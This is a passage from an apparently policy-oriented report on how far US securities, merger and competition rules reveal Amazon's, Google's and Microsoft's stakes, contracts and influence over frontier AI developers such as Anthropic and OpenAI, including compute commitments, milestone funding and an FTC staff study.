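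Google's stake in Anthropic became public through a lawsuit, when court papers showed that it owned roughly 14% of the company, as Nolan reported in June 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, did not name Anthropic in its financial reports. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Alphabet attributed large investment gains to "a private company" in its 2026 filings, and used the same words for the customer behind a $20 billion commitment.

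Amazon named Anthropic in its accounts and gave the dollar value of its holding but not the percentage, so outsiders had to estimate it. In June 2026 Nolan cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens, or $135 billion to $160 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion at the time.

INDmoney, an investing platform, explained how to get a figure near 20%. In June 2026 Amazon's accounts showed $92.5 billion of Anthropic preferred stock and $97.9 billion of convertible notes. The total, $190.4 billion, is 19.7% of $965 billion.

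These estimates were reasonable, but they counted notes that Amazon had not yet converted in the same way as shares it already owned, and the method could not show how many shares the notes would become. Accounting rules also led Amazon to value the two differently. By Cape Fear Advisors' calculation, Amazon valued its preferred stock at about $56 per underlying share at the end of September and its notes at about $79. On the same date, Anthropic valued the same notes $15.7 billion lower than Amazon did.

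A regulator with no special powers would have known before the listing that Amazon and Google each owned between a seventh and a fifth of Anthropic. That was probably enough to decide whether a stake deserved a closer look. But the regulator would not have known how far Amazon's stake could grow or on what terms, and it would have known about Google's stake only because a court case happened to reveal it.

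### What a prospectus shows and what it leaves out

A company that sells shares to the public must file its important contracts as exhibits alongside its prospectus. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits on October 26, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, an investors' rights agreement, and the documents that set up the trust and the founders' voting company. Rijo points out that these terms were private before then.

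Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for company disclosures, lets companies black out parts of the contracts they file if the text is immaterial to investors and the company treats it as private or confidential. Companies make that judgment themselves, although SEC staff can ask to see what they removed. Anthropic blacked out chip prices, several conversion prices, the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends and the amounts of computing capacity on which some of Amazon's depends.

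The redactions matter more to a regulator than to an ordinary shareholder. The exhibits show that Google can make funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, but the revenue targets are redacted, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic will meet them easily or has to push sales hard to get the money.

Companies also decide which contracts are important enough to file. The rocket company SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic but had not filed their agreements as exhibits, and in May 2026 SEC staff asked about them. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX argued that it didn't need to file them because either side could end them with 90 days' notice. By October the two companies had changed the terms, and Anthropic's filing showed that neither could give notice before January 2027.

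The section of Anthropic's prospectus that lists large owners does not cover Amazon or Google. SEC rules require a company to list everyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors observed in its November issue that Anthropic defined both principal holders and related persons by voting shares, so the company's largest business relationships fell outside the sections meant to show them.

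An amendment published on November 17, a day before Anthropic set its share price, projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% and Google 13.7%, assuming a price of $74. The final figures were slightly lower because Anthropic sold more shares to the public than planned and set the price at $83, so Google's $10 billion bought 120 million shares instead of 135 million.

A prospectus describes ownership at one moment. Anthropic will have to publish a list of large holders every year, but the list covers only voting shares, so it will not include Amazon or Google. Neither company has to announce a change in its stake as a Schedule 13D filer would, though Amazon may convert more notes at the end of any quarter and Google may still have to provide another $10 billion of financing.

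Outsiders can at least make better estimates than before, because Anthropic's shares now have a market price. They can divide the value of Amazon's stake, as reported in its accounts, by that price to estimate how many shares it holds. This will not work for Google while Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its accounts.

### Testing Amazon and Google against the rule

Class N stock does not count toward the 5% threshold. It is not registered, because Anthropic listed only Class A, and it is not voting stock, because its holders cannot vote for directors. They can vote on changes that harm their own class, but the SEC's general definition of a voting security requires a current right to vote for directors.

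Class N shares convert into Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If that qualified as a right to acquire voting shares within 60 days, Amazon would count as the owner of 1.9 billion Class A shares and would be far above the 5% threshold.

Amazon's Class N shares almost certainly do not make it a beneficial owner of Class A shares, because it has no right to convert them and keep the Class A shares. The Class N shares convert only when Amazon transfers them, and the new holder gets the votes. Amazon therefore could not convert its shares just before a shareholder vote and vote them.

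The power to sell a share also makes someone its beneficial owner, but the rule excludes non-voting shares, and the shares Amazon has the power to sell are non-voting Class N shares. Those shares become Class A shares when Amazon chooses to sell them, so arguably Amazon decides in practice when those votes come into existence. However, it never owns the Class A shares.

The answer would change if Amazon sold the shares but kept some power over them. If it sold 5% of the company to a fund on the condition that the fund vote as Amazon wished, Amazon would share the power to vote Class A shares and would have to report. It might also have to report if it and the buyer merely agreed to vote together, since they would then be a group.

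Amazon's notes add nothing to its count because they convert into Class N shares, which also makes the 12% cap irrelevant. Even if the notes converted into Class A shares, the cap might not keep those shares out of the count, because Amazon can waive it.

The rule against schemes to evade reporting is unlikely to help either. Amazon accepted non-voting stock when Anthropic was private and its investors didn't have to report their stakes, whatever the size. The SEC would have to show that Amazon and Anthropic chose non-voting stock with a later listing in mind, and the companies could easily point to other reasons, such as Anthropic's wish to stay independent.

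### What a sale or a vote would change

The same shares would be treated quite differently if someone else held them. If Amazon sold its whole stake to one unaffiliated investor, that investor would get 1,936 million new Class A shares, about 18% of the enlarged class, and would have to report within five business days. The percentage is based on Anthropic having at most about 8,600 million Class A shares now, after subtracting the Class N shares of Amazon, Google, the other buyers in the private sale and the Public Benefit Fund.

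An investor who buys Class A shares on the market reaches 5% at roughly 430 million shares, which would have cost about $36 billion at the listing price. Amazon's stake was worth more than four times as much. Amazon could cross the threshold the same way, and if it then had to file Schedule 13D, it would also have to describe its agreements about Class N shares and notes.

Giving Class N shares voting rights would not by itself produce a very informative filing. Amazon acquired its stake before Anthropic registered any shares, so it could probably use the short form, Schedule 13G, as an exempt investor. That form would leave out Amazon's plans and its contracts with Anthropic. The prospectus has already disclosed more than the form would, so the main gain would be regular updates.

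Google's position would be less clear because an exempt investor may acquire no more than 2% of a company's stock in 12 months. Google bought 0.9% of Anthropic's stock in the private sale, but anything else it acquired over the previous year would also count toward the limit. If the total passed 2%, Google would have to certify that it was a passive investor or file the long form.

### Who may have to file on Anthropic

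The co-founders, whose control is already well known, are the people most likely to appear in a filing. Schedule 13D measures a holder's percentage of a registered class, which can be very different from its percentage of the votes. The Class F share carries more than half of the general vote, but neither it nor the trust's Class T share would itself trigger a report, because Anthropic has not registered either class.

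The founders' Class A shares do count toward the 5% threshold. Each founder owns about 240 million, or roughly 2.8% of the class, so none passes 5% on that holding alone. But they decide together how to vote the Class F share. If that makes them a group, the SEC would treat the group as owning all their Class A shares, about 19% of the class.

Dario Amodei may also have to count shares he does not own, because two charities that hold Anthropic stock have permanently given him their votes. Rijo found the agreements among the exhibits.

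News coverage of the listing mentions no Schedule 13D or 13G on Anthropic, but it is too early to draw conclusions from that. The founders got their shares before the listing, so they can file the shorter Schedule 13G. Their deadline would be 45 days after the end of December, in mid-February 2027. Large investment funds have the same deadline unless they own more than 10% of the class.

If those filings arrive, anyone searching the SEC's database for Anthropic's large owners will find its founders and perhaps some investment funds, but not the two companies that own more than a quarter of it.

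### Why OpenAI's investors file nothing

OpenAI has submitted a draft registration statement but has not listed its shares. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites press reports from October 2026 that put the listing in 2027 and said OpenAI was raising at least $30 billion in the meantime. Until OpenAI registers a class of voting shares, its investors do not have to report their stakes on Schedule 13D, however large those stakes are.

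The best public figures date from October 28, 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business. Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold roughly 27% on an as-converted basis. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board of the business, would hold about 26%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

Those percentages are now out of date. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank, already an investor, expected to own about 13% afterward.

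An outsider can estimate the other stakes from these numbers. OpenAI would be worth $840 billion with the new money, so Amazon's $50 billion would buy about 6% and Nvidia's $30 billion about 3.6%. If Microsoft invested nothing more, its 27% would shrink to about 23%:

27% × 730 ÷ 840 = 23.5%

The estimate of Amazon's stake in OpenAI may be too high, because part of its investment was conditional. All the estimates also leave out money that OpenAI has since raised. They are about as good as the estimates of Amazon's stake in Anthropic were before the prospectus, and they have the same weakness: readers can't tell from a dollar amount what votes or conversion rights come with it.

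SEC staff may already know more, because a draft registration statement normally lists the holders of more than 5% of a voting class, and the staff review it in private. The public will see it only when OpenAI files publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares to investors.

If OpenAI went public, Microsoft would come under the rule only if it held more than 5% of a registered voting class. As an early investor, it could then probably file the shorter Schedule 13G, as could Amazon if its Anthropic shares carried votes. If OpenAI instead gave its cloud partners non-voting shares, as Anthropic did, Microsoft and Amazon would not have to file.

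SpaceX bought all of the developer xAI in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer own xAI shares directly. SpaceX published a prospectus in June and now files quarterly reports with the SEC. Anyone who holds more than 5% of a registered class of its voting shares must report the stake, but the filing covers SpaceX as a whole, including its rocket and satellite businesses.

Google has owned shares in SpaceX since 2015, when it and the fund manager Fidelity together invested $1 billion for just under 10% of the company. If Google still has more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares, the rule covers its indirect interest in xAI. The rule does not cover Google's much larger direct stake in Anthropic.

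## What influence do investments, board rights and compute contracts give?

Amazon and Google can't vote for any of Anthropic's directors, so any influence they have must come from other rights or from contracts. The clearest case of influence without votes came in November 2023, when Microsoft helped reverse the firing of OpenAI's chief executive. Its power came from its computing capacity and its license to OpenAI's technology. No investor is publicly known to have made a developer drop a safety measure or change a decision about releasing a model, although Microsoft once launched a product built on an OpenAI model after OpenAI had warned it not to rush.

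### The FTC staff study

The most detailed evidence comes from the FTC staff study of January 2025, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It asked the five companies for their agreements, their internal reasons for making them, and their analysis of how the deals affected competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the staff added public information up to January 2025.

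The staff could therefore compare what a contract allowed with what a company hoped to get from it. But they had to protect business secrets, so they often wrote only that "at least one partnership" had a particular term. Readers usually can't tell whether the term binds OpenAI or Anthropic, or whether several unusual terms come from the same contract.

The staff did not assess whether the deals broke the law or harmed competition. They wrote that consultation rights might let a cloud company influence a developer, but that the companies had used them to different extents. Two commissioners dissented in part, in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

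The amounts in the study are far out of date. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon, for example, has since grown from $4 billion to $110 billion.

### What a cloud company learns from its partner

The study's best evidence of actual use is for information rights. One cloud company looked at weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner. A document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which would help the cloud company decide what to build.

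Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's models or training methods, and at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. A company in the study called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

Knowing a developer's finances helps a cloud company in negotiations, because it can see how badly the developer needs more capacity and how much the developer can afford to pay. This knowledge also helps a cloud company that sells competing models, but it does not let the cloud company tell the developer what to do.

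### Board seats and vetoes

From about 2019 until March 2023, the investor Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. FTC staff noted that the overlap lasted more than three years but did not describe any decision it affected. Directors owe duties to each company they serve, so a shared director is not simply one company's representative at the other.

Google has no board seat or board observer at Anthropic, according to press reports on the court papers that revealed its stake. A shareholding report would not show this unless filers also had to disclose board rights.

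A veto can be valuable even if its holder never uses it. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, and news outlets reported that it needed Microsoft's agreement. After negotiating for most of the year, the two companies reached a deal in October that gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%, rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The veto was probably only part of the reason Microsoft got these terms, since it also gave up existing rights in the deal.

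### OpenAI in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and Microsoft had no seat on it. On November 17, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and was building major products on its models, but it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

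By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter that threatened to follow them unless the board resigned, and said Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

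The FTC staff quote an interview Nadella gave that week. If OpenAI disappeared, he said, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and Microsoft also had the people, the compute and the data.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible. At a new company, they would have had to find chips and rebuild their models from scratch. Microsoft already had the data centers and a license to the technology, so the employees could have continued much of their work there.

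The board faced other pressure to reinstate Altman. Nearly all the staff wanted him back, many of them expected to profit from a planned sale of employee shares, and other investors lobbied for his return. The board might have reinstated him even without Microsoft's offer. Microsoft's influence also had clear limits, since the company could not prevent the firing and did not know it was coming.

None of this depended on the exact size of Microsoft's stake. A report that gave only the percentage would have shown a regulator that Microsoft mattered to OpenAI, but not that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work on its own.

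Microsoft got its observer seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis. With an observer already in place, Microsoft would probably have learned earlier of the plan to replace the chief executive, unless the board had met without the observer. When Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, competition authorities in several countries were examining the partnership. OpenAI planned to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

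The crisis came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival developer through SpaceX, argued that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The jury rejected his claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the crisis. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Her reported account does not mention Microsoft. If she is right, a developer's own management can weaken its safety checks without pressure from an investor.

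### Exclusivity and release terms

An exclusive contract can stop a developer from buying compute elsewhere. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019, so OpenAI depended on how quickly Microsoft could add computing capacity. In October 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was not supplying servers fast enough.

Moving to another provider is also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that it was still moving 17 months later. A developer that has written its software for one company's chips may have to rewrite parts of it to use another's.

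Other terms cover where a developer can sell its models. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own service by offering a much better model there. One cloud company wanted such a deal to include equal features, prices and marketing, and marked simultaneous release as its "core ask".

A simultaneous-release term could affect safety by preventing a developer from offering a new model only through its own service for the first few weeks, which it might want to do so that it could watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly. But the term would not force the developer to release a model it wanted to hold back entirely. The FTC staff did not report whether such a term had ever changed a release date.

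### Funding that depends on milestones

An investor can promise a developer money but release it only when the developer meets a target. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes two such arrangements in Anthropic's October filing:

- **Google** agreed to provide up to $20 billion, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months and partly on conditions in certain compute contracts with other companies. Google can defer the part tied to revenue.
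- **Amazon** agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

Google's terms give Anthropic a reason to keep sales growing, while Amazon's give it a reason to keep expanding on Amazon's cloud. In principle, either set of terms could discourage Anthropic from delaying a model.

The incentive is probably weak now because Anthropic has a lot of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash and investments at $131 billion in October, and it raised another $107 billion in November from its listing and the private share sale. Google has since spent half of its promised $20 billion on shares, so Google and Amazon together could still withhold up to $25 billion, about a tenth of what Anthropic has. Anthropic also told investors that it had historically exceeded Google's revenue targets.

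The same terms would matter much more to a developer about to run out of cash. A regulator would therefore need to know about the developer's finances as well as the contract.

### Anthropic's compute bills

Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers far more than any of them has invested in it. The table uses the latest available figures, from the final prospectus where possible.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Period | Known to own Anthropic shares? |
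| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Until June 2033 | Yes |
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent for chips | Five years | Yes |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, but either side can end it early | No |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it uses less capacity than it expected. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the problem, although it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. Sean (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so Google will be paid late if it builds its data centers late.

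The contract minimums average about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion a year for Amazon. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $32.6 billion at an annual rate, so the two minimums together would take more than four-fifths of a year's revenue at that rate. But revenue has been growing fast. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later.

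Rijo found in the contract that the notes Broadcom accepts in place of rent normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt. The rate is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary because they count different things. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts its signed contracts at $671.5 billion, of which $441.7 billion is non-cancelable. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The difference is about equal to the additional $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for capacity using Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its own table of commitments.

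A minimum payment gives the supplier a right to money but no right to decide how Anthropic trains or releases its models. The supplier's influence comes mainly from controlling computing capacity that Anthropic can't quickly replace. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, warns that cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". This warning is not evidence that any of them has done so.

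### SpaceX, a supplier without a stake

SpaceX shows how a company can have leverage over a developer without owning any of it. It competes with Anthropic through its subsidiary xAI, which makes the Grok models, and rents Anthropic a large amount of computing capacity built on Nvidia's chips. SpaceX was not among the seven buyers in Anthropic's private share sale, and there is no public report that it owns Anthropic shares.

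According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026. That is about twice what Anthropic spent each month on all compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year.

The deal consists of more than one agreement. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. Cancelling requires 90 days' notice, so the first agreement could end as early as April. If SpaceX withdrew all the compute, Anthropic would have about three months to replace it or cut back on training and serving customers.

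Anthropic can leave on the same short notice, which gives it more freedom than its contracts with Google and Amazon do. If demand fell or a cheaper supplier appeared, it could stop paying SpaceX long before it had spent $120.5 billion. The short notice is a risk to Anthropic mainly while capacity is scarce.

A reporting threshold based on the size of compute contracts would cover SpaceX, but one based on shares would not, however low it was set. The contract's headline amount would be misleading unless the notice period was reported with it.

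### Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces

Many businesses buy Claude through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from Anthropic, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Lichtenberg reports that these sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026.

The share may already have peaked. It was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it must have been below 44% in the third quarter.

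A cloud company that runs such a marketplace could raise its fees, promote its own models above Claude or, in an extreme case, stop selling Claude. Anthropic says the arrangements also give the cloud company "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase probably reflects higher sales at least in part, so it is not evidence that the cloud companies raised their rates.

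Marketplace sales also benefit the developer. FTC staff found documents suggesting that developers wanted access to the cloud companies' business customers, and at least one intended to launch on cloud platforms ahead of its own service. Losing any of these marketplaces would be expensive for Anthropic, but customers can buy Claude from three competing cloud companies or from Anthropic itself. A cloud company that dropped Claude would risk sending those customers to a rival.

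### What leverage the developers have

Cloud companies also depend on AI developers for much of their contracted business. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI compute and attributes 89% of it to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion and most of Microsoft's total. Amazon has $248 billion from the two developers. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts.

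Cloud companies' investments make them more dependent on AI developers. Between January and September 2026, Amazon reported $62.9 billion of gains on its stakes in private companies, mostly from Anthropic. If Amazon used its contracts to damage Anthropic, it would harm one of its largest customers and reduce its own reported profits.

Developers have also spread their business among suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, although it still calls Amazon its main cloud provider and training partner. When Anthropic announced its latest agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Even so, using several kinds of chip makes it easier to shift work if one supplier raises its prices or delivers late.

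OpenAI went from one cloud provider to several. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025, in a deal that also committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The deal gave OpenAI more freedom to choose its suppliers but greatly increased its financial commitment to Microsoft.

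When chips are scarce, a developer needs its cloud company more than the cloud company needs it, because the cloud company can easily rent the capacity to someone else, while the developer may wait months for a replacement. In 2023 developers told reporters that they could hardly get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. If the cloud companies build too much capacity, they will need OpenAI and Anthropic more than the developers need any one of them. A threshold based on ownership would not reflect this change.

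### Has an investor changed a safety or release decision?

The closest known examples involve Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. In February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot built on a version of the model. The chatbot soon became notorious for strange and hostile replies to users. In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of adding the model to Bing too quickly.

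In June 2024, The New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without approval from a safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, but later confirmed that some of them had.

In both cases, Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and decided for itself when to release it to users. It did not make OpenAI change its own decision. The power to release a model can matter as much for safety as influence over its developer, because the public uses the same model either way. A regulator would learn about this power from the license, not from the size of Microsoft's stake.

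There is no comparable public case for Anthropic. Its prospectus lists conflicts of interest with its investors as a risk, but companies list risks whether or not they have happened. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. She was describing incentives and did not point to a decision that Amazon or Google had changed.

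The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that investors don't exert such influence. A cloud company could raise a concern in a private meeting, or a developer could avoid a decision because it expected its largest supplier to object. Outsiders would rarely hear of either. FTC staff could demand internal documents and asked about product releases in their orders, but their published report does not describe a case in which a cloud company made a developer launch sooner or test less.

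### Do fixed bills make slowing down too costly?

Some people worry that large compute bills will pressure developers to keep releasing more capable models, even if no investor asks them to. A developer that pays only for the compute it uses can cut costs when it slows down, but one that owes large minimum payments can't, so it needs the revenue.

A partial test of this influence came on November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's listing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

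This was more than some readers of Anthropic's prospectus had expected. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

The fixed bills did not prevent the delay, and a rough calculation suggests why. At the average rates above, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon come to about $3.2 billion over six weeks. Anthropic owes that money whether or not it trains the model, so the cost of the delay is any revenue it loses because the new model arrives later. In the meantime, it can use the chips to serve customers or to run the smaller experiments that Amodei said would continue.

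A much longer pause would be harder. Adding Broadcom's rent and the full payments to SpaceX brings the yearly bill to about $90 billion, excluding Microsoft, staff and other costs. Anthropic's roughly $238 billion would cover that for about two and a half years with no revenue. In practice, customers would keep paying for the existing models, and Anthropic could cancel the SpaceX contracts or pay some of Broadcom's rent in notes. But if rivals released better models, customers would start to leave while most of the bills stayed the same.

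The November delay is therefore good evidence that a rich developer can afford to wait six weeks, but not that it could wait longer. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause long enough to reduce Anthropic's revenue could also make the company miss Google's targets, and Google could then withhold money just as Anthropic began to need it.

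## What do merger and national-security reviewers already see?

US competition agencies can demand almost any document about Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic, but the companies do not have to report these stakes routinely. The main merger-filing law depends on voting rights, as Schedule 13D does. The UK competition authority uses a broader test that includes contracts and computing power. It has examined four AI partnerships and closed each case at the first stage. The US committee that reviews investments for national-security risks would consider a board observer's seat only if the investor were foreign.

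### Filing before a deal closes

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large merger or share purchase. Both sides file and then generally wait 30 days. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* (2017) lets either agency ask for more documents during that time, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. An agency that wants to stop the deal must go to court.

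According to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), since February 17 a buyer may have to file if the deal would leave it with more than $133.9 million of the other company's voting shares and assets. The companies must also be of a certain size, unless the buyer would hold more than $535.5 million.

This threshold is very low for a company as valuable as Anthropic. At the listing price, a buyer would pass it with about 1.6 million Class A shares, or 0.02% of the class, but would need about 430 million to reach the Schedule 13D threshold.

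Amazon and Google still do not have to file, because the Act covers only securities that let their holder vote for directors, now or after conversion. For the same reason, the buyers in Anthropic's private share sale would not have had to file for those shares. An unaffiliated investor that bought Amazon's shares might have to file, because the shares would then carry votes.

Convertible notes need no HSR filing when an investor buys them, whatever they are worth. If they convert into voting shares, the investor may have to file before converting, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* explains. For example, if Tarn's $10 billion note can convert into voting shares of Larch, Tarn files nothing when it makes the loan but must file and wait before it converts. Schedule 13D, by contrast, counts those shares even if Tarn never converts. A note that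 converts only into non-voting shares never needs an HSR filing.

A right to appoint directors does not necessarily change this. FTC staff concluded that convertible non-voting stock was not a voting security even though it came with a right to appoint two directors (FTC 1996). A lawyer who later wrote to the FTC understood the staff's position to be that such stock might count as voting if its holder could appoint at least half the board (FTC 2012). An investor with one board seat or an observer would fall well short of that.

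The Act also exempts investors who buy up to 10% of a company's voting securities "solely for the purpose of investment". Under an FTC rule, this means having no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. When the agency adopted the rule in 1978, it listed competing with the company among the things that could be inconsistent with that purpose. Amazon and Google sell models that compete with Claude, so they might not qualify for the exemption even if they held only a few percent of Anthropic's voting shares.

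### Deals that need no filing can still be illegal

The law against anticompetitive acquisitions is broader than the law on reporting them. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the US merger statute, applies to any stock, with or without voting rights. In 2005 a federal appeals court let the Justice Department pursue a case against the cooperative Dairy Farmers of America, which had given up its voting rights in one of two competing dairies but kept its financial interest in both.

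The agencies could therefore challenge Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic even though neither company had to file, but they would have to learn about it some other way, such as from the press or a competitor's complaint. The Act also allows them to challenge a reported deal after letting it go ahead.

### The dispute over the longer form

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer HSR form, which took effect in February 2025. The FTC's *HSR Form Updates* explained that companies with overlapping businesses or supply relationships had to provide more information than other filers. Many cloud companies and AI developers have both. The FTC's 2023 proposal would also have made filers name certain large creditors, holders of non-voting securities and board observers, but the agency dropped those questions before adopting the form.

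A federal court in Texas struck down the new premerger notification form on February 12, 2026, in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce. The court found that the FTC had not shown the form was "necessary and appropriate" for deciding whether a deal was illegal. The FTC itself said the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026).

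On March 19 an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal. The FTC went back to the old form that day, though companies may still use the longer one. In May the FTC asked the court to pause the case until December 31 while the agency considered a revised version. Powell, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Asks Fifth Circuit to Put HSR Rules Appeal on Hold*, expect the revision to run well into 2027 if the FTC starts a formal rulemaking. They point out that the agencies can still ask for the information the new form required during the waiting period.

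Neither form would have revealed Amazon's stake in Anthropic to the agencies, because a longer form only adds detail about deals that companies already have to report. The ruling matters more for any agency that wants to create a new reporting duty by regulation, since it may have to show in court that the information is worth the cost of providing it.

HSR filings are also confidential. The agencies can use them in legal proceedings and Congress can obtain them, but the public usually learns only that a filing existed, and only if the agencies end the waiting period early and publish a notice. In 1985 two appeals courts ruled that the FTC could not share filings even with state attorneys general, so a state that wanted to know who owned a frontier developer would have to ask the companies.

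### A ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) applies the ban to corporations that each have more than $54.4 million in capital and retained profits, unless either has less than $5.44 million in competing sales. Frontier AI developers and large cloud companies easily exceed the $54.4 million threshold.

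The ban also does not apply if either company's sales in competition with the other are less than 2% of its total sales. Amazon's worldwide sales were $575 billion in 2023, and 2% of that is $11.5 billion. If its sales in competition with Anthropic were below that amount, an Amazon executive could have joined Anthropic's board without breaking this law. Because the limit is a percentage of total sales, a very large company with many other businesses can have more competing sales and still qualify.

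Section 8 does not require companies to report shared directors. The agencies usually find them by comparing published lists of directors, or because someone complains. Its ban refers to directors and officers, so it is less clear whether board observers are covered, and it does not cover vetoes or rights to consult with management.

### What the FTC can order without a deal

The FTC can demand information without waiting for a transaction. The HSR Act preserves the agencies' other powers to obtain documents and testimony "at any time". The most useful of these here is section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency used to study AI partnerships. Section 6(b) lets the FTC ask about a company's management, conduct and relations with other companies. A 6(b) order could therefore cover non-voting shares, notes, compute contracts and board rights together.

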